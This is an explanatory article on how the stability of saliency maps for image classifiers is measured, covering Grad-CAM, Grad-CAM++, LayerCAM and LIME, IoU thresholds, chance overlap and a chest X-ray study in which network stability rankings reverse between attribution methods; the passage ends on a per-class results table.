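# Measuring the stability of saliency explanations: map overlap, changing model rankings and the limits of high AUC

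## Saliency maps, prediction scores and the meaning of stability

A saliency map is a grid of scores over an image that shows how much each location mattered to one prediction by a computer model. It is usually displayed as a heat map, with warm colours over the most important areas. Researchers use these maps to check what evidence a model relies on, because a model can make correct predictions from irrelevant details. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) mentions models that predicted horses from copyright watermarks and pneumonia from metal tokens.

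Researchers also measure the stability of saliency maps, which is how similar two maps for the same image remain when one specified factor changes, such as the stage of training or the noise in the image. They usually compute both maps, score their similarity and average the scores over many images. A common score is intersection-over-union (IoU), the area that two marked regions share divided by their combined area. Some studies then rank models by stability, but the ranking can depend on the procedure that produced the maps. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) compared three networks that classified chest X-rays almost equally well. The most stable network under one procedure came second under another. Part of the reason is arithmetic, which an example image with four locations can show.

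### Activations and gradients

An image classifier takes the pixels of an image and returns a raw score for each class on a fixed list, such as "pneumonia" or "normal". The class with the highest score is the prediction. A last step, softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

Most of the classifiers in this literature are convolutional neural networks. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters over its input, and each filter produces a grid of numbers called a feature map or channel. The numbers are called activations. A high activation at the top left of a channel means the filter's pattern occurs somewhere near the top left of the image. Deeper layers respond to more complex patterns, but on coarser grids. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) expected the last convolutional layers to offer the best compromise between complex meaning and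 spatial detail. In VGG, a widely used network, the last of these grids is 14 by 14 for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, so each cell corresponds to a block of 16 by 16 pixels.

The gradient of a class score with respect to one activation is the rate at which the score changes when that activation changes slightly and all the others in the layer stay fixed. If the gradient is 1, adding 0.01 to the activation raises the score by about 0.01, and if it is −1, the score falls by about the same amount. Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, computes the gradients for a whole layer in one backward pass. Gradients describe only the effect of small changes, so they may not predict what would happen if a pattern were removed from the image.

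### Three ways to combine them

An attribution method computes a saliency map from a model and an input. Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM start from the same activations and gradients but differ in how they turn the gradients into weights.

In the formulas below, Aₖ(i) is the activation of channel k at location i, gₖ(i) is the gradient of the chosen class score with respect to that activation, and Z is the number of locations. ReLU(x) equals x when x is positive and 0 otherwise.

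Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each channel and weights the whole channel by that average:

wₖ = (1/Z) · Σᵢ gₖ(i)

map(i) = ReLU( Σₖ wₖ · Aₖ(i) )

Selvaraju and colleagues apply the ReLU at the end to keep only the features that raise the class score; negative locations probably belong to other classes. Averaging the gradients gives every location in a channel the same weight, so the channel's own pattern enters the map intact (or inverted, if the weight is negative), even when the gradients vary across locations. According to *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026), this loses the spatial distribution of relevance within the channel.

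Grad-CAM++ also gives one weight to each channel, but it builds that weight from the positive gradients alone and multiplies each of them by a coefficient α:

wₖ = Σᵢ αₖ(i) · ReLU( gₖ(i) )

The map then follows from the same weighted sum as in Grad-CAM. The designers had images in mind that contain several instances of an object, for which a plain average may locate the regions badly. In its general form α contains second and third derivatives of the output. The usual shortcut is to treat the output as the exponential of the raw score. In a network that is linear for small changes, the second and third derivatives of that exponential are proportional to the square and the cube of the ordinary gradient, and the common factor cancels. The result is the formula that Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, found in working code, where Sₖ is the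 sum of all activations in channel k:

αₖ(i) = gₖ(i)² / ( 2·gₖ(i)² + Sₖ·gₖ(i)³ )

Where the gradient is zero, the formula would give 0/0, and the code sets α to zero.

LayerCAM has no channel weight at all. It multiplies each activation by its own gradient, if that gradient is positive, and then adds up the channels. The documentation of the TorchCAM software library, TorchCAM's *Class activation map*, gives it in this form:

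map(i) = ReLU( Σₖ ReLU( gₖ(i) ) · Aₖ(i) )

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues designed *LayerCAM* to give reliable maps at earlier layers as well as the final one, because they wanted finer detail than the final layer allows.

Whatever the method, researchers then usually scale the map's values to run from 0 to 1 and enlarge the map to the size of the image. Scaling removes the absolute size of the scores, so the top location gets a 1 whether its raw value was large or tiny.

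### Four locations

Suppose a layer has two channels and four locations, with these values:

| | Location 1 | Location 2 | Location 3 | Location 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1, activations | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Channel 1, gradients | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Channel 2, activations | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Channel 2, gradients | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

For Grad-CAM, the weight of channel 1 is (1 − 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0, so it contributes nothing, and the weight of channel 2 is (0 + 0 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.25. The weighted sum of the channels is 0, 0, 0.25, 0. Dividing by the maximum gives 0, 0, 1, 0, so Grad-CAM marks only location 3.

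For Grad-CAM++, the activations of channel 1 add up to 4. At location 1 the gradient is 1, so α = 1/(2 + 4) = 1/6. At location 2 the gradient is −1 and α = 1/(2 − 4) = −1/2, but the ReLU sets that gradient to zero, so the location adds nothing to the weight. Channel 1 therefore has weight 1/6. In channel 2 the activations add up to 1, α at location 3 is 1/(2 + 1) = 1/3, and the weight is 1/3. The weighted sum is 2/6, 2/6, 1/3, 0. The first three values are equal, so the scaled map is 1, 1, 1, 0. Location 2 appears in the map because channel 1's weight, which comes only from location 1, applies to the whole channel.

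LayerCAM weights each channel's activations separately at each location. Channel 1 gives 2·1 = 2 at location 1 and 2·0 = 0 at location 2, and channel 2 gives 1·1 = 1 at location 3. The sum over channels is 2, 0, 1, 0, and the scaled map is 1, 0, 0.5, 0.

| Scaled map | Location 1 | Location 2 | Location 3 | Location 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
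| LayerCAM | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

So one network, one image and one class give three different maps, with no randomness anywhere and no error in any of the sums.

Draelos and Carin consider a special case in which we can check whether one of these maps is right. If the last convolutional layer feeds a single fully connected layer, the class score is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. The gradients are then the weights, so activation times gradient is exactly what each location contributed. In the example, those contributions are 2, −2, 1 and 0. Grad-CAM misses the location that raised the score most, and Grad-CAM++ gives the maximum value to a location that lowered it. Their method, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by its gradient and keeps the sign. After the final ReLU, it gives the same map as LayerCAM in this example.

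That match is partly luck, though. LayerCAM discards negative gradients before summing over channels, so a location that contributes 2 through one channel and −3 through another would still be highlighted, even though its net contribution is −1. When several layers follow the one under study, the contributions also no longer add up to the score in this simple way.

The example also exaggerates how much α varies. Lerma and Lucas ran 10,000 photographs through a VGG network and found that α was almost always close to 1/2, because the second term in its denominator was small compared with 2. In the example, that term is 4 for location 1 and 1 for location 3. With α fixed at 1/2, the scaled Grad-CAM++ map would be 1, 1, 0.5, 0, which marks the same three locations less evenly. Lerma and Lucas conclude that Grad-CAM++ is in practice Grad-CAM with the negative gradients removed. They also object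 that α is numerically unstable, with values beyond a million in magnitude. This seems to matter little for layers whose activations are never negative, because the denominator can approach zero only where the gradient is negative, and the ReLU excludes those locations from the weight.

Two other methods need no gradients. One is LIME, which *GLIME* (2023) describes. LIME divides the image into super-pixels (small patches from a segmentation algorithm) and runs the classifier on many copies of the image, each with a random set of patches blanked out. It then fits a linear model that predicts the class score from which patches were visible, and uses each patch's coefficient as its importance.

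Selvaraju and colleagues describe Zeiler and Fergus's occlusion method, which covers part of the image and runs the classifier again. The more the class score falls, the more the covered part mattered.

### Accuracy, AUC and the stages of training

Accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 when every positive case scores above every negative one.

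A classifier's AUC and accuracy can differ. Suppose it scores two patients with a disease at 0.9 and 0.4, and two without it at 0.6 and 0.3. Three of the four possible pairs of a sick and a healthy patient are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. With a cut-off of 0.5, the classifier gets two of the four patients right, an accuracy of 50%. If it instead scored the sick patients at 0.45 and 0.4 and the healthy ones at 0.2 and 0.1, the AUC would be a perfect 1, but the accuracy at the same cut-off would still be 50%. For more than two classes, researchers can compute the AUC for each class against the rest and take the average. In the chest X-ray study, a network with an AUC of 0.995 had an accuracy of 93.6%.

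AUC and accuracy depend only on a model's outputs, so they are identical for two networks that return the same scores, even if one relies on the lungs and the other on a metal token in the corner of the image. A high AUC therefore puts almost no limit on what the saliency maps look like.

The networks in these studies are usually pretrained, meaning that developers first train them on a large general collection of images, typically the labelled photographs of ImageNet. In transfer learning, developers adapt a pretrained network to a new task by keeping its convolutional layers (the backbone), replacing its final layers (the head) and training on the new images. The backbone is frozen if its parameters stay fixed while the head learns. Fine-tuning then trains some or all of the backbone too, generally in smaller steps. Elangovan and Ting trained the head with the backbone frozen, then fine-tuned,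 and compared a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from each phase.

With a frozen backbone, a given image always produces the same activations, so the formulas above can give different maps for two checkpoints only if the gradients differ. Fine-tuning the backbone can change both the activations and the gradients.

Training also involves chance. A random seed is the number that starts the computer's random number generator, and it determines choices including the initial values of the new layers and the order of the training images. Two runs with different seeds produce different networks, often with very similar accuracy.

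### What changed between the two maps

A stability score compares two maps, and its meaning depends on what differed in how they were produced. When the maps come from different architectures or attribution methods, "agreement" is a better word than "stability". Published studies use various other names.

| What changes | What stays fixed | Term | Other names in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input, for example by added noise | Model, method | Stability | Consistency |
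| Random seed | Architecture, image, method | Stability | Repeatability, within-architecture consistency |
| Training stage | Architecture, image, method | Stability | Semantic drift |
| Architecture | Image, method | Agreement | Reproducibility, across-architecture consistency |
| Attribution method | Model, image | Agreement | (Lack of it:) the disagreement problem |

In a framework that Elangovan and Ting cite, researchers affiliated with the US Food and Drug Administration use the term "consistency" for the case where only the input changes and the model stays the same. If the prediction stays the same but the map changes, the attribution method may be magnifying trivial differences, or the network may really be responding to other parts of the altered image.

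Retraining with a new seed produces a second model, and it is less clear that the two models' maps should match. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, concede that separately trained models need not have the same interpretation, though they consider some robustness desirable. The effect of the seed is also hard to isolate. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, describe ten variants of each network as differing only in seed, but their training procedure also splits the images in ten different ways, which would change the training data too.

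Stability is even harder to interpret across training stages, because the second stage is meant to change the model. A saliency map may shift during fine-tuning because the network has learned to rely on more relevant parts of the input, in which case low stability is not a fault. High stability could mean that the network still relies on the wrong parts.

Architectures differ in their layers and often in the size of their grids, so some of the disagreement between their maps may come from differences in resolution. Arun and colleagues compared maps from different architectures and from retrained copies of the same architecture on chest X-rays, using an index of structural similarity on which identical maps score 1. For XRAI, a method that scores whole regions, two separately trained copies of one architecture reached 0.643 on images of collapsed lungs, and two different architectures reached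 0.487. On pneumonia images the figures were 0.836 and 0.754. The retrained copies were more alike in both cases, as one would expect. But for SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, the maps of different architectures were more alike than those of retrained copies on the collapsed-lung images. Each figure comes from a single pair of networks, so this reversal may be due to chance. Still, it is a reason not to infer the similarity between architectures from the similarity between retrained copies, or the reverse.

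When only the attribution method changes, as in the four-location example, any difference between the maps comes from the calculation, not the model. The calculation can differ even between programs with the same name. Lerma and Lucas found programs called Grad-CAM that drop negative gradients. On the four locations, such a program would mark 1, 2 and 3, while the original formula marks only 3. LIME has more settings, since the user chooses how to segment the image and what to put in place of the hidden patches. *GLIME* lists black, a blur and the average colour as common replacements. LIME also samples at random. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) used LIME's default of 1,000 altered copies for 50 patches, out of 2⁵⁰ possible combinations, so two runs on the same model and image can give slightly different maps.

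Studies can also change two things in turn. Elangovan and Ting measured stability between training stages for three architectures with LayerCAM, then repeated the measurements with Grad-CAM++. Each IoU is a stability score for one network under one method. Their main claim is about a ranking reversal, in which one network scores higher than another under LayerCAM but lower under Grad-CAM++.

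## How the overlap of two saliency maps is scored

The ranking reversal in the chest X-ray study is in average IoU. IoU compares masks, in which every location is either in or out, so researchers first have to turn each saliency map into a mask. Several choices in this step can change the score even when the model stays the same.

### From two maps to one score

For one image, the usual calculation has four steps:

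1. Scale each map to run from 0 to 1, by subtracting its lowest value and dividing by its range.
2. Apply a threshold to each map. The locations above the threshold form the mask.
3. Count the locations that lie in both masks (the intersection) and the locations that lie in at least one (the union).
4. Divide the intersection by the union.

IoU, also called the Jaccard index, is 1 for identical masks and 0 for masks that share nothing. Researchers compute it for every test image and usually report the mean. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, calls the mean the most natural way to combine the scores.

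Scaling makes every value depend on the map's peak, so a change in the peak alone can change the mask. Suppose a map has the raw values 10, 4, 4 and 0. They scale to 1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0, and with a threshold of 0.2 the mask covers three locations. If the peak rises to 25 and nothing else changes, the scaled values are 1, 0.16, 0.16 and 0, and the mask covers only the peak. The IoU of the two masks is 1/3, although the four locations rank in the same order in both maps.

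A map can also be zero everywhere, for example when the ReLU at the end of Grad-CAM removes every location. If both masks are empty, the IoU is 0/0. In *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods*, Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019) use the same index to study which species live in the same places, and give such cases the value expected by chance. A program could also return 0, return 1 or skip the image, and the choice would affect the average if many maps were empty.

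### Where to set the threshold

A value threshold keeps every location that scores above a fixed value, such as the 0.2 that Elangovan and Ting used, so the area of the mask depends on the shape of the map. The mask is small if the map has one sharp peak on a low background, but it can cover most of the image if the background is high.

A top-share threshold keeps a fixed share of the locations, so every mask has the same area. In *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026) kept the top 20% to compare each network's maps before and after quantization, which stores the network's weights with fewer bits so that it can run on small devices. The drawback is that a fixed area can force the mask to include locations that the map doesn't mark as important. If only 5% of a Grad-CAM map is above zero, a top-20% mask has to include many locations that score exactly zero,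 and the program's tie-breaking rule determines which ones. Ties are also common in LIME maps, because LIME gives every pixel in a patch the same score.

Chmiel, Kwiecień and Motyka (2023), in *Saliency Map and Deep Learning in Binary Classification of Brain Tumours*, set the threshold with Otsu's method, which tries every cut through a map's values and keeps the one that makes the values within each of the two resulting groups most alike. They argued that no fixed value would suit all their networks and images, because some networks produce stronger activations and some tumours are easier to see. Scaling removes differences in overall strength but not in how the values spread out below the peak, so the objection still partly applies to scaled maps. With Otsu's method, the area of the mask still varies from map to map.

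The threshold affects the IoU even when the maps are very similar. Re Depaolini and Hasson trained networks to predict how authentic an image looks to people, then compared the maps of retrained copies at three top-share thresholds. For the Barlow Twins network, the Grad-CAM maps had a mean correlation of 0.99, but their mean IoU was 0.77 at the top 5%, 0.84 at the top 15% and 0.88 at the top 25%. Larger masks also overlap more by chance, which may account for part of the rise.

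### Chance overlap

Suppose one mask covers a share p of the image and an unrelated mask covers a share q. A given location lies in both with probability pq, and in at least one with probability p + q − pq. Of the locations in the union, the share that we should expect to find in both masks is therefore

chance overlap = pq / (p + q − pq)

If the two areas are equal, the formula simplifies to p/(2 − p). Chung and colleagues prove that it gives the exact expected IoU when each location enters each mask independently. For masks of a fixed size, it is an approximation, which is close if the grid has many cells.

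| Share of the image in each mask | Chance overlap |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.026 |
| 15% | 0.081 |
| 20% | 0.111 |
| 25% | 0.143 |
| 50% | 0.333 |
| 90% | 0.818 |

An IoU of 0.8 is far above chance for masks that each cover 20% of the image, but slightly below chance for masks that each cover 90%. Two masks of the larger size must share at least 80% of the image, so 0.8 is the lowest IoU they can have.

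The table also helps in interpreting low scores. Rabbi and colleagues found that the LIME maps of EfficientNet-B0, a compact network, had a mean IoU with the original maps of 0.143 after quantization to 8 bits and 0.128 after quantization to 4 bits. They give no chance level, but both scores are close to the 0.111 expected by chance with top-20% masks. The corresponding scores for DenseNet161 were 0.799 and 0.780.

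A paper can easily report the chance level alongside the score. *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages* (2026), a study of which parameters language models use for mathematics, derives a chance level for its own masks. Chung and colleagues also subtract the chance value from the observed one, so that 0 means no association and a negative score means that the masks overlap less than expected by chance. In *AtomEx*, Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) compare highlighted regions with boxes that mark the object. They divide the share of the highlighted region that lies inside the boxes by the share of the image that the boxes cover, so a random mask scores about 1.

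This baseline is too low for real saliency maps because their highlights do not fall at random. Photographers put the subject near the middle, and lungs take up roughly the same part of every chest X-ray. Suppose that two models highlight only the central half of the image, and that each picks 20% of the image at random within that half. Each mask then covers 40% of the half, and the expected IoU is 0.4/(2 − 0.4) = 0.25. This is more than twice the chance value in the table, even though neither map contains any information about the particular image.

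A stricter baseline uses maps of other images. To test stability between two checkpoints, for example, one can compare the first checkpoint's map of one patient with the second checkpoint's map of another. If maps of the same patient have an IoU of 0.70 and maps of different patients have an IoU of 0.65, most of the overlap comes from regions that the maps usually highlight, so the score reveals little about individual images. The small gap does not show that the model is unstable, because relying on those regions may be a real and stable part of how it works.

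### A ten-cell example

Two maps can have a high IoU and very little in common. Consider an image with ten cells in a row and these two scaled maps:

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Map B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0 |

Map A peaks in cell 1 and map B peaks in cell 8. With a value threshold of 0.2, A's mask contains every cell except cell 9, and B's contains every cell except cell 10. The masks share eight cells and together cover all ten, so the IoU is 0.80.

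If two masks each leave out one of ten cells at random, they leave out the same cell one time in ten, which gives an IoU of 1. Otherwise the IoU is 0.8, so the average overlap by chance is 0.82. An IoU of 0.8 is the lowest score that masks of this size can get, even though it looks like strong stability.

The result depends on the threshold. With a value threshold of 0.5, each mask contains only the peak and the IoU is 0. A top-10% threshold also keeps one cell per map and gives 0. Otsu's method gives 0 too, because it splits the values into the two most uniform groups, which here are the peak and the other nine cells.

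### Other measures of similarity

Researchers also use measures that need no mask, or that describe only one aspect of the change. Most of them give a very different picture of the ten cells:

| Measure | Calculation | Maps A and B |
|---|---|---|
| IoU above 0.2 | Shared area divided by combined area | 0.80 |
| Top-k Jaccard, k = 1 | The same, for the k highest cells | 0 |
| Pearson correlation | Covariance divided by the product of the standard deviations | −0.03 |
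| Spearman correlation | Pearson correlation of the ranks | 0 |
| Structural similarity (SSIM) | Agreement in mean, contrast and pattern | −0.03 |
| Centre-of-mass displacement | Distance between the average positions, weighted by score, divided by the length of the image | 0.14 |
| Entropy change | Difference in how concentrated the maps are | 0 |

Top-k Jaccard is the same as IoU with a top-share threshold. It does not depend on the order of the cells within the top k, or on anything ranked below them. A highlight that moves by one cell can lower the score as much as one that moves across the whole image.

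Pearson correlation uses all the values and stays the same if we add a constant to a map or multiply it by a positive number, so it needs neither scaling nor a threshold. But a few very high cells can dominate it, and a large area where both maps are near zero counts as agreement. This is one way maps with a correlation of 0.99 can still differ in nearly a quarter of the combined area of their top-5% masks, as they did for Barlow Twins.

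Spearman correlation uses ranks, which reduces the influence of extreme values but gives no special weight to the top of the ranking. *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (2026), which compares rankings of training documents, rejects it partly for this reason and partly because large rank differences near the bottom can dominate the result. Most locations in a saliency map are usually unimportant, and their order may be little more than noise.

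Rank-biased overlap addresses this problem. It computes the share of items that two rankings have in common in the top 1, the top 2, the top 3 and so on, and takes a weighted average:

RBO = (1 − p) · Σ_d p^(d−1) · (number of items shared in the top d) / d

The parameter p (not the mask area here) determines how quickly the weights fall. In *Assessing the Noise Robustness of Class Activation Maps*, Sarkar, Bora and colleagues (2025) divided each image into segments, ranked the segments by their average score and compared the rankings with and without noise, using p = 0.9. At this value, swapping the top two segments lowers the similarity score by 0.1, while swapping the tenth and eleventh lowers it by about 0.004.

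Sarkar and colleagues preferred rank-biased overlap to a normalised distance between pixel values. In their examples, the distance was large for a map whose ranking had barely changed and failed to reflect a clear change in another. But rank-biased overlap depends on how the algorithm segments the image, and a tiny change can swap the ranks of two segments with almost equal scores. It also has no definite value for the ten cells, because eight of them tie in each map.

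SSIM comes from research on image quality. With μ for the mean of a map, σ² for its variance, σ_AB for the covariance and two small constants C₁ and C₂, the formula is

SSIM = (2μ_A μ_B + C₁)(2σ_AB + C₂) / [(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

If the two maps have the same mean and variance and the constants are negligible, SSIM equals the Pearson correlation, which is why the ten cells give −0.03 for both. This may also be why the two measures were so close in the quantization study, where the Grad-CAM maps of DenseNet161 at 8 bits had a correlation of 0.977 and an SSIM of 0.975. Programs usually compute SSIM in a small window that slides across the image, then average the results. In a window where both maps are zero, only the constants remain and the score is 1, so two maps with large empty areas can score well even if their highlights differ.

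The centre of mass is the average position in a map, weighted by score. Elangovan and Ting divide the distance between two centres by the diagonal of the image. The measure is easy to interpret, but it cannot distinguish a map with one highlight in each lung from a map with a single highlight halfway between them. High background scores also reduce the distance between centres. In the ten cells, the peaks are seven cells apart, but the centres are only 1.35 cells apart because the cells that score 0.3 keep both centres near the middle.

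Chmiel and colleagues' results show that centre-of-mass distance and IoU can rank pairs of maps differently. For Grad-CAM maps of tumour images, ResNet50 and EfficientNetB7 had the highest IoU of any pair of networks they compared, 0.851, with centres 12.1% of the diagonal apart. VGG16 and EfficientNetB7 had closer centres, 10.7% apart, but an IoU of only 0.711. Maps that cover different areas around a similar centre would produce this pattern. The distances may not be exact, because the published formula divides by the number of pixels instead of the map's total score, which would move the centre of a faint map towards the corner where the coordinates start.

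Entropy measures how widely a map spreads its scores. It is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the score at location i divided by the map's total. H is 0 if one location has the whole score and log₂ N if N locations share it equally. Elangovan and Ting subtract the entropy after fine-tuning from the entropy before it, so a positive change means that the map became more concentrated. Entropy does not depend on where the scores are located. Maps A and B both have an entropy of 2.99 bits, so the change is 0 even though the peak has moved.

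*Unifying VXAI* lists several other measures, including the earth mover's distance, which is the least movement needed to turn one map into the other. Unlike IoU, it scores two regions that don't overlap as more similar when they are closer together.

These measures sometimes rank networks in the same order. In the quantization study, Pearson correlation, SSIM and top-20% IoU ranked the five networks identically in all four comparisons with the original maps (Grad-CAM and LIME, at 8 and 4 bits). In the chest X-ray study, the order of the three networks by correlation was the reverse of their order by IoU for both attribution methods. One of many differences between the studies is that Rabbi and colleagues kept the area of the masks constant and Elangovan and Ting did not.

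### Resolution and smoothing

Smooth maps tend to overlap more. Suppose two maps each highlight a square 10 pixels wide, with the second square shifted 10 pixels to the right of the first. The squares touch but do not overlap, so the IoU is 0. If a coarser method highlights squares 40 pixels wide with the same shift, they share a strip 30 pixels wide out of a combined width of 50, and the IoU is 0.6 even though the evidence has moved the same distance.

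The formula for chance overlap does not correct for this. A square 40 pixels wide covers only about 3% of a 224 by 224 pixel image, so chance overlap is still below 0.02. Maps of other images from the same model are also a better baseline here, because they are equally smooth.

Re Depaolini and Hasson found that their Grad-CAM maps generally overlapped more than their LIME maps. For Barlow Twins at the top 5%, the mean IoU was 0.77 with Grad-CAM and 0.52 with LIME. They suggest that this may be because Grad-CAM maps are smoother, or because LIME is noisier, since it estimates importance from a simplified model. IoU alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

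Enlarging a map also makes it look more detailed than it is. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the last convolutional layers of common ResNet and DenseNet networks have a 7 by 7 grid, so the enlarged map has 50,176 pixels, all computed from 49 values. On the original grid, a top-20% mask has about ten cells. Two unrelated ten-cell masks share two cells on average, but about one pair in ten shares four or more, which gives an IoU of at least 0.25. Such an overlap would wrongly appear highly significant in a statistical test that treated the 50,176 pixels as independent.

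Strict thresholds make this worse. The top 5% of a 7 by 7 grid is two or three cells. If two masks contain the same two cells, replacing one cell in one mask lowers the IoU from 1 to 1/3.

### Averages over images

A mean IoU of 0.5 could come from a model whose maps have an IoU of 0.5 on every image, or from one whose maps are identical for half the images and do not overlap at all for the rest. The second model might be more worrying in practice, because a user cannot tell which kind of image they are looking at. The spread is often wide. For retrained copies of DenseNet161, Re Depaolini and Hasson report a mean IoU of 0.41 at the top 5%, with a standard deviation of 0.26. Sarkar and colleagues use the median instead, which is less sensitive to a few extreme images but also does not reveal them.

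Averaging over images can also make IoU and the Dice score rank models differently. The Dice score, or F1, is a common alternative to IoU and equals 2·IoU/(1 + IoU). *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) points out that one always rises with the other, and concludes that the choice between them does not matter for comparing similarities. This holds only for single pairs of masks. Suppose model X has IoUs of 1 and 0 on two images, and model Y has 0.45 on both. X has the higher mean IoU, 0.50 against 0.45. X's Dice scores are also 1 and 0, but Y's are 0.62 on both images, so Y has the higher mean Dice score, 0.62 against 0.50.

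When a value threshold produces masks of varying area, researchers also have to compute the chance overlap image by image, which requires the area of every mask. Suppose half the masks cover 10% of the image and half cover 90%, and both masks of each pair have the same area. The chance values are then 0.053 and 0.818, with a mean of 0.435, but applying the formula to the average area of 50% gives 0.333.

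## Chest X-rays: three accurate networks change places

Elangovan and Ting presented the chest X-ray study in a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They argue that a general claim about the stability of a model's explanations is scientifically invalid if it rests on a single attribution method. In their view, researchers should either test the claim with several methods or restrict it to the one they used.

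### Three networks at two checkpoints

The networks sort chest X-rays into five classes: normal, pneumonia, tuberculosis, COVID-19 and lung opacity, a broad label for areas that look whiter than they should. The training set has 11,733 images, the validation set 1,675 and the test set 3,354. The classes are very uneven in size, with 1,202 test images of lung opacity but only 141 of tuberculosis.

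All three networks were pretrained on ImageNet and have roughly 20 million parameters each. They differ mainly in how their layers are connected. In ResNet50V2, each block of layers computes a correction and adds it to the block's input, which a shortcut carries past the layers unchanged. InceptionV3 runs filters of several sizes in parallel and stacks their outputs, so one stage can respond to both small and large patterns. In each block of DenseNet201, every layer receives the feature maps of all the earlier layers, which *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks* (2016) calls the network's "collective knowledge".

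Training took 20 epochs, or passes through the training images. For the first ten, the backbone was frozen and only the final layer was trained. For the other ten, everything except the normalisation layers was trained, at a tenth of the earlier learning rate. The checkpoints from epochs 8 and 19 were then compared. They were chosen to give as much contrast as possible between the two phases while avoiding the unsettled first epochs and possible overfitting at the end. The validation AUC had almost stopped rising by epoch 8, and by epoch 19 it was at least 0.999 for every network.

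At epoch 8, each network therefore still relies on features that it learned from photographs. *When Fine-Tuning Changes the Evidence* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) calls the change in the maps by epoch 19 semantic drift and also associates it with stable classification performance.

Each image has twelve maps, one for every combination of network, checkpoint and attribution method. All the maps come from the end of the last convolutional block and use the value threshold of 0.2. Each IoU compares the masks from one network's two checkpoints under one method, such as InceptionV3's LayerCAM masks at epochs 8 and 19.

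No score compares a LayerCAM map with a Grad-CAM++ map, so similar stability scores under both methods don't show that the methods highlight similar places. If LayerCAM highlighted the left lung at both checkpoints and Grad-CAM++ highlighted the right lung at both, the IoU would still be 1 under each method, indicating perfect stability.

### The correct-predictions filter and the class weights

The scores include an image only if all three networks classified it correctly at both checkpoints. This rule removed 924 images, or 27.5% of the test set, and left 2,430.

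The filter matters because fine-tuning corrects mistakes. If a network classified an X-ray as normal at epoch 8 and as pneumonia at epoch 19, we should expect the evidence for its answer to change. On the remaining images the answer is correct both times, so a change in the saliency map can't be explained by a change in diagnosis. The filter also ensures that all three networks are tested on the same images, so none can look more stable just because its images were easier.

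This filter limits the results to images that every network could already classify with a frozen backbone. InceptionV3 was clearly the weakest of the three at that stage, so its errors probably account for many of the exclusions. The scores don't cover the harder images, for which a doctor might most want an explanation. The filter also keeps the predicted class constant but not the network's confidence. An image would pass if the probability of pneumonia rose from 0.4 to 0.95, and its map might change because the network had found more signs of the disease.

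The single score for each network and method is an average of the mean IoU in each class, weighted by inverse class frequency so that rare classes would count. An unweighted average of the class means would already have given each class a weight of 0.2. Inverse-frequency weighting gives tuberculosis 0.528 and lung opacity 0.062, so more than half the weight in each headline score goes to tuberculosis, which has 4.2% of the test images.

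### The ranking reversal

| Network | IoU with LayerCAM | IoU with Grad-CAM++ | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | −17.3% |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | −1.3% |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | −26.2% |

InceptionV3 leads DenseNet201 by 0.078 under LayerCAM but trails it by 0.047 under Grad-CAM++. InceptionV3's score falls by 0.134, about 17% of its LayerCAM score of 0.777, while DenseNet201's falls by 0.009. In their conclusion, Elangovan and Ting describe the first two networks as roughly equal under LayerCAM, and InceptionV3's lead there is 0.019 if every image counts equally.

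ResNet50V2 comes last under both methods, but its score depends on the method at least as much as InceptionV3's does, falling slightly further in absolute terms and much further in relative terms. The paper nonetheless calls ResNet50V2 universally unstable, to distinguish it from InceptionV3, whose stability it says depends on the method. ResNet50V2's rank can't fall because it is already last. Since a ranking can stay the same while the scores change a great deal, reversals are a poor measure of how much the method matters.

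The results for InceptionV3 vary widely by class. The last column below shows how much each class contributes to the weighted fall of 0.134:

| Class | Weight | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ | Fall | Share of the weighted fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.235 | 0.806 | 0.622 | 0.184 | 32% |
| Pneumonia | 0.087 | 0.774 | 0.606 | 0.168 | 11% |
| Tuberculosis | 0.528 | 0.775 | 0.688 | 0.087 | 34% |
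| COVID-19 | 0.089 | 0.720 | 0.404 | 0.316 | 21% |
| Lung opacity | 0.062 | 0.767 | 0.725 | 0.042 | 2% |

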